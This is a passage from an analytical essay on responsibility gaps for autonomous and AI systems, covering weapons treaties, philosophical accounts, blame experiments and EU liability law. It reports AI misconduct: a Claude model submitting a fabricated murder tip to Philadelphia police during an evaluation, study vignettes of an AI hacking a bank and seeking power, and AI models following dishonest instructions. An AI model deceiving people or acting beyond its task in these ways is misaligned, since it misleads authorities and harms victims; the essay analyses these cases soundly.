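Campaigners against autonomous weapons took up the argument early. According to Simpson and Müller, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch presented a version of Sparrow's objection as the central moral case against these weapons. Opponents also say that robots can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. These two objections would remain even if someone could always answer for the killing.

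In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for years. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. During it, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Halfway through, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

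On 20 November, the conference decided that experts would keep drafting rules on autonomous weapons until 2028 and recommend whether the rules should be binding. It did not agree to start negotiating legally binding regulation, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

### Robots with managers

Sparrow treats the robot as if it acted alone. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), says this misdescribes today's military robots and self-driving cars. He thinks they have a limited kind of agency but use it in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage what they do. Those people therefore answer for the robot much as a manager answers for a subordinate. It is hard to say which of them is the manager. It may be the driver who has to watch the road, or the company that monitors the cars and updates their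 software.

This fits most present systems better than Sparrow's picture does, but the comparison with a manager has a limit. If a manager trained and supervised an employee properly and the employee does something nobody could have expected, the employee is usually to blame, not the manager. If a robot does it, there is no employee to blame. So Nyholm gives us good reason to hold the supervisors accountable and to give them forward-looking responsibility, but he doesn't show that one of them will always be blameworthy.

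Other philosophers deny that there is a special gap, or that it would be a problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that responsibility is a single thing with a single set of conditions. He is right that someone may lack the control that blame requires and still owe others an explanation or a change in behaviour. But Matthias's argument was mainly about blame, so Tigard's point doesn't refute much of it.

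Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), doubts that a responsibility gap would be bad. He argues that nobody has said clearly enough when gaps occur, and he rejects the two main reasons for fearing them, which are their supposed bad consequences and Sparrow's condition for a just war. Sparrow's condition looks too strict, since even Sparrow allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody could justly be held responsible, and he objects only to weapons that make such deaths typical.

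Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), deny that anyone who deserves blame escapes it. Either the harm was a blameless accident, or the designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for letting it happen. They worry instead about a "control gap", where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. Their reply seems the strongest of the three. It accepts that there may be nobody to blame for a particular death and denies only that this is a defect in our practice of blaming. But like Johnson's reply, it needs a standard of acceptable risk.

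### Four gaps and one mistake

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have argued about too narrow a problem. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which are easiest to tell apart in a single case. Suppose a city council uses a private company's learning system to detect benefit fraud. The system flags an honest man, a caseworker stops his payments, and he loses his flat.

- There is a culpability gap if nobody is blameworthy for the harm. Perhaps nobody at the company or the council could have predicted or prevented this mistake.
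- There is a moral accountability gap if people can't explain their own actions to others. The caseworker can't tell the man why she stopped his payments, because she doesn't know why the system flagged him.
- There is a public accountability gap if public officials can't explain a decision to a body entitled to question them. The councillors hold an inquiry, but the company keeps its model secret.
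- There is an active responsibility gap if people don't recognise their forward-looking responsibility, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it. The engineers think false accusations are the council's business, and the caseworkers have neither the time nor the training to check.

A remedy for one gap may not help with another. Software that explains its results would help the caseworker talk to the man, but an explanation after the event doesn't mean that anyone could have foreseen the mistake. Compensation might get him another flat without telling him what happened. The active responsibility gap is probably the best place to start. Caseworkers with enough time and training would catch some mistakes before anyone lost a home. A caseworker with that time and training who still ignored an obvious mistake would be blameworthy, so the culpability gap would shrink too.

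Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing for meaningful human control, a standard that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worked out in detail. Its two conditions apply to the people and the organisation as well as to the machine.

The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons and facts relevant to the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It succeeded only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing. A fraud detector that reacts to frequent changes of address has the same fault, however often it is right.

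The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand what it can and can't do, and to know that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver could not control the car when he crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

Having a person present isn't enough for meaningful human control, since an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have it. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a self-driving car in a lane of its own, with signs it can read, might be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it. A weapon on a present-day battlefield probably would not be, because the morally important features there are too hard for a machine to interpret.

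People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant under this standard, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad goals. Even if the council's system met both conditions, it could still make a rare mistake. The person who understood its limits would then have to answer the man's questions, but she might not deserve blame. The standard does make it harder to use ignorance as an excuse, because anyone who deploys a system that nobody understands has failed to meet it.

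### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that in some groups of people and machines a gap is unavoidable. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the members of the group, machines included, and they propose four axioms:

1. Attributability: only members who helped to cause the outcome get a share.
2. Foreseeability bound: no member's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew.
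3. Non-vacuity: at least one member gets more than a trivial share.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback cycle that includes both people and machines. For example, a doctor acts on a program's recommendation, and the program then adjusts to what the doctor did. The theorem doesn't apply if the machines pass results to people but never adjust to how people respond.

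Tibebu and Shemtaga score each machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Call the lowest score in the cycle Λ, and the number of members in the smallest such cycle |C_min|. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the cycle, and that none of these members can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By axiom 2, that is also the most responsibility any of them can have, so:

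total responsibility ≤ |C_min| × (1 − Λ)

By axiom 4, the total must be 1. That is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|.

For a trader and two trading programs in a cycle, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the level of autonomy, Λ, is 0.70, each of the three can have at most 0.30 of the responsibility. Their shares then total at most 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to nobody. If Λ is 0.62, each can have up to 0.38, which allows a total of 1.14, and the contradiction disappears. But the trader still can't have more than 0.38, so the programs must have the rest. If Johnson is right that programs can't be responsible, this cycle has a responsibility gap at any level of autonomy above zero.

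The proof uses only axioms 1, 2 and 4. The contradiction arises because axiom 2 limits each share to what that member could foresee, while axiom 4 requires the shares to add up to 1. So the theorem puts Matthias's gap into mathematical form, but it does not show whether anyone should accept the axioms.

We have good reason to reject axiom 2. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so by axiom 2 he has at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody has the rest. Yet he acted alone, without any learning machine or feedback cycle, and he is plainly responsible for all of it. He did wrong by taking the risk, and Johnson said the same about the people who release the worm.

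Axiom 4 is doubtful too. Nissenbaum and Floridi both hold several people fully responsible for the same harm, which makes the shares add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several defendants pay for the whole harm. That rule also seems to conflict with a fixed total.

They also say that an acceptable division exists whenever autonomy is below the threshold. But their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, and in the revolver case it adds up to a sixth. Their tests on 3,000 simulated groups don't justify that assumption, because the tests check only that the formulas behave as derived.

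Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole helped to cause the outcome, which is close to Hanson's view. They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals. But we can escape the theorem with a smaller change, by holding a person fully responsible for harm that results from a risk she had no good reason to take.

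## Who is blamed, and who pays, when such systems cause harm?

When an automated system causes harm, courts and newspapers usually have to name someone to blame, and they often pick the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Nissenbaum worried that people would use the computer as a scapegoat, but in Elish's cases they use the operator.

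### The person nearest the machine

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only whether the system had signaled the valve to close, not whether it had closed, so the operators thought it was shut. They also misread other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame went to the operators. But a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the company that built both reactors never sent operators new instructions, though one of its engineers had urged it to.

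The death of Elaine Herzberg is a harder case. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the software was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

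Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. A year later, a county prosecutor said she saw no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, though. Watching the road was her job, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But nobody else faced charges, which fits Elish's description. People watch badly when a machine does nearly all the work, and the investigators criticised Uber for doing too little about this known problem. The people who left Vasquez alone in the car with the emergency braking off deserved some of the blame too.

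John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who see a serious harm want to punish whoever caused it. As robots cause more of the harm, people will look for a culprit among the robots and those who make them. But a robot can't deserve punishment, and often its makers won't either. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap. He thinks it makes scapegoating more likely and could weaken trust in the law, although it might also persuade some people to give up on retribution.

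Compensation doesn't close this gap, since a family can receive a large cheque and still want someone in prison. But Danaher's argument depends on a prediction about whom people will want to blame, which psychologists have started to test.

### Experiments on blame

In an early study, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automated cars. Vasquez's case, which ended without a trial, had the same structure.

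AI agents have more freedom than those cars did, and Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied that freedom in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They recruited 689 people in Britain and the United States for five studies. Participants read about Henry Brown, who used a popular AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

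The first study had 50 participants and a single story, in which Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to rob the bank. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. In their explanations, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee.

The second study compared three levels of AI agency. At the low level, Brown told the AI to break into the accounts. At the medium level, he asked only for money and the AI chose the method. At the high level, he merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided that money would increase its own influence. The fourth study added a developer to the low and medium stories, and the fifth described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. These were the average ratings, with cause first and blame second:

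| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack (low) | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| AI chooses the method (medium) | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| AI chooses goal and method (high) | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
| Low, with a developer | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
| Medium, with a developer | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| Medium, with the AI in two parts | 25 / 28 | model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | – |

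Participants mostly blamed whoever decided to rob the bank. Raising the AI's agency from medium to high made almost no difference, even though the AI in the high-agency version was pursuing power for itself.

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to rob the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When it asked only for money and he chose the method, they rated his at 94 and the AI's at 26. People therefore blame a person who carries out an order to rob a bank far more than an AI that does the same, presumably because they think the person could have refused.

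In the medium story, adding a developer lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36 and his causal rating from 51 to 38, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the developer without blaming Brown less. The new story also made Brown look worse, since he now went shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

The contrast between Brown and the AI is weaker than it sounds. The AI's ratings also fell, by 5 or 6 points, and the two drops did not differ significantly. The comparison is also between different groups of participants, who read stories that differed in more than the developer. When Brown had ordered the robbery himself, adding a developer did not reduce his blame.

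The fifth study found a larger effect. Describing the AI as two components lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. This should worry anyone concerned with the problem of many hands, because a longer list of contributors seems to make each human look less guilty, even when the extra contributors are only parts of one program.

Carro and Lagnado found that participants still held humans responsible when the AI acted on its own, and they say this runs counter to the responsibility gap. But the developers in their stories were clearly at fault. One knew from tests that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, and the other skipped tests that experts said could have revealed the problem. No participant read about a developer who did everything right, which is the case Matthias's responsibility gap concerns.

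A story about a careful developer would not have settled the matter either, because findings like these show how people assign blame, not how they should. If most people blamed a careful developer, that might only confirm Danaher's fear of scapegoating.

A more practical reason not to copy people's intuitions is that some people may choose to be vague if it reduces their blame. Brown got far less blame for a vague request than for an explicit order, which seems fair if he had no idea what the AI would do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead hand the reporting to a machine and set it a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to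 16% were honest.

The participants never had to tell the machine to lie. A user who wants the profits of a crime could ask an AI agent for "results" and avoid asking how it gets them. Such a user deserves about as much blame as one who orders the crime, but a jury that follows the pattern in the bank study may treat him leniently. Köbis and colleagues also found that AI models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human assistants did, so the user is less likely to be refused.

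### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for making good any damage they caused. The idea resembled company law, under which a company can own property and a court can order it to pay, without anyone supposing that it has a mind.

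More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do and owed too much to science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal status suited robots. Treating a robot like a human person would give it human rights, such as the right to be paid, and treating it like a company wouldn't work because a company has people who direct it.

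The Parliament later changed its mind, stating in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. This is close to Johnson's view of computers, but the Parliament was making policy and didn't have to decide whether a machine could ever be a moral agent.

The Commission then proposed two laws. The AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier to sue a person or company whose carelessness with an AI system caused harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the carelessness had led to what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The other law, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), was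 adopted. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

### Who pays under the new directive

The directive imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it.

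Suppose a robot lawnmower injures a girl in Ghent because its vision software mistakes her foot for a clump of grass. A Chinese company made the mower, a German company supplied the software and a Belgian company imported it. If the software was defective, all three are liable, the importer because the manufacturer is outside the EU. Her family can claim the full damages from any one of them, and will probably choose the company that is easiest to sue. That company can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. However, a small software company can agree with the manufacturer beforehand that the manufacturer won't seek a share from it.

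This solves much of the problem of many hands for the victim, because the companies have to work out their shares among themselves. It also looks similar to Floridi's faultless responsibility, because every contributor is fully liable regardless of intent. But the directive applies only to businesses in the supply chain, and only if the product was defective.

It also requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. So Matthias's lift company could no longer avoid paying compensation just by saying that the lift had changed its own parameters. In member states that allow it, the company might still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with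 the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

The executive who missed his meeting would get nothing in any case, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. It also does little about harm caused by people who use a sound product badly. The man who lost his flat after a council relied on a fraud detector would probably have to sue the council under national law, a kind of claim that the withdrawn directive might have made easier.

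### An AI that owns its own money

The directive always depends on there being a business to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) imagines a case without one, in which an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Its code may come from volunteers around the world, so there is no obvious company to hold liable either.

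Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind think personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies create for practical purposes. They say a society can give an AI only those rights and duties that solve a problem. For instance, an AI could sign contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it was conscious.

Their model is maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign shell companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay it. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

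The main objection to electronic persons is that companies would use them to protect themselves from liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised it in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), a response to the European proposal. A company could put its riskiest work in the name of an electronic person with very little money. If something went wrong, the victim would win her case against the machine but collect almost nothing, and the company would keep its profits.

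Restricting personhood to agents without an identifiable owner helps, but it also gives owners a reason to become hard to identify. The comparison with ships is weaker than it first appears. Arresting a ship works because it is valuable, can only be in one place, and usually has an owner who wants it back. An agent may have spent its money, and copies of its software may be running in other countries. A law could require every agent to carry insurance, but someone would have to buy the policy, and a court could make that person liable without treating the agent as a person. Limited personhood may still be useful for an agent that has outlived everyone connected with it and still has money. For other agents, it seems safer to make people register as owners before they switch the agent on.

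Criminal law is harder to adapt, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of it. Each person might do something innocent, such as delivering a package, without knowing the purpose. The user may have asked for something legal. The law doesn't recognize criminal intent in an AI, so nobody involved may have had it.

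Krook considers punishing the AI itself but finds this unsatisfying in practice. He would instead extend criminal liability among the people involved. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable when the risk is common knowledge, and developers would be strictly liable when there is harm to the public or a systemic risk. Strict liability is easier to defend for developers, since they can test an agent before they sell it. A courier who earns a few euros for a delivery can't find out much about the plan, and convicting him without proof of fault would make him another moral crumple zone.

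### The Philadelphia tip

A small case from 2026 shows what being responsible for an AI agent can involve. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, entered a made-up tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives.

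Anthropic had asked Claude to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, but nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions were not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't forbid submitting forms.

This is hardly a responsibility gap. Anthropic may not have foreseen a false murder tip, but a model that performs tasks on random web pages will eventually come across a form, and some forms go to the police. Someone could have added a line to the instructions or run the exercise on copies of the pages. In Carro and Lagnado's terms, this was medium agency, because people set the task and the AI chose how to do it.

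Anthropic answered for the tip as a company. It told the police on 7 October, nine days after discovering what had happened, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met its representatives. It also informed the White House. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and similar incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

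The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Their complaint seems fair whether or not Claude is a moral agent. For more than ten weeks, they couldn't ask anyone for an explanation because they didn't know there was anything to explain. If the tip had reached a detective, he might have spent part of that time looking for a witness who didn't exist.

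Anthropic had built the model, written the instructions and run the exercise, so it was easy to tell whom to ask, and the company had nobody else to blame. If a customer had given the same instructions to the same model, the police would have had two companies to question, and each could have blamed the other.
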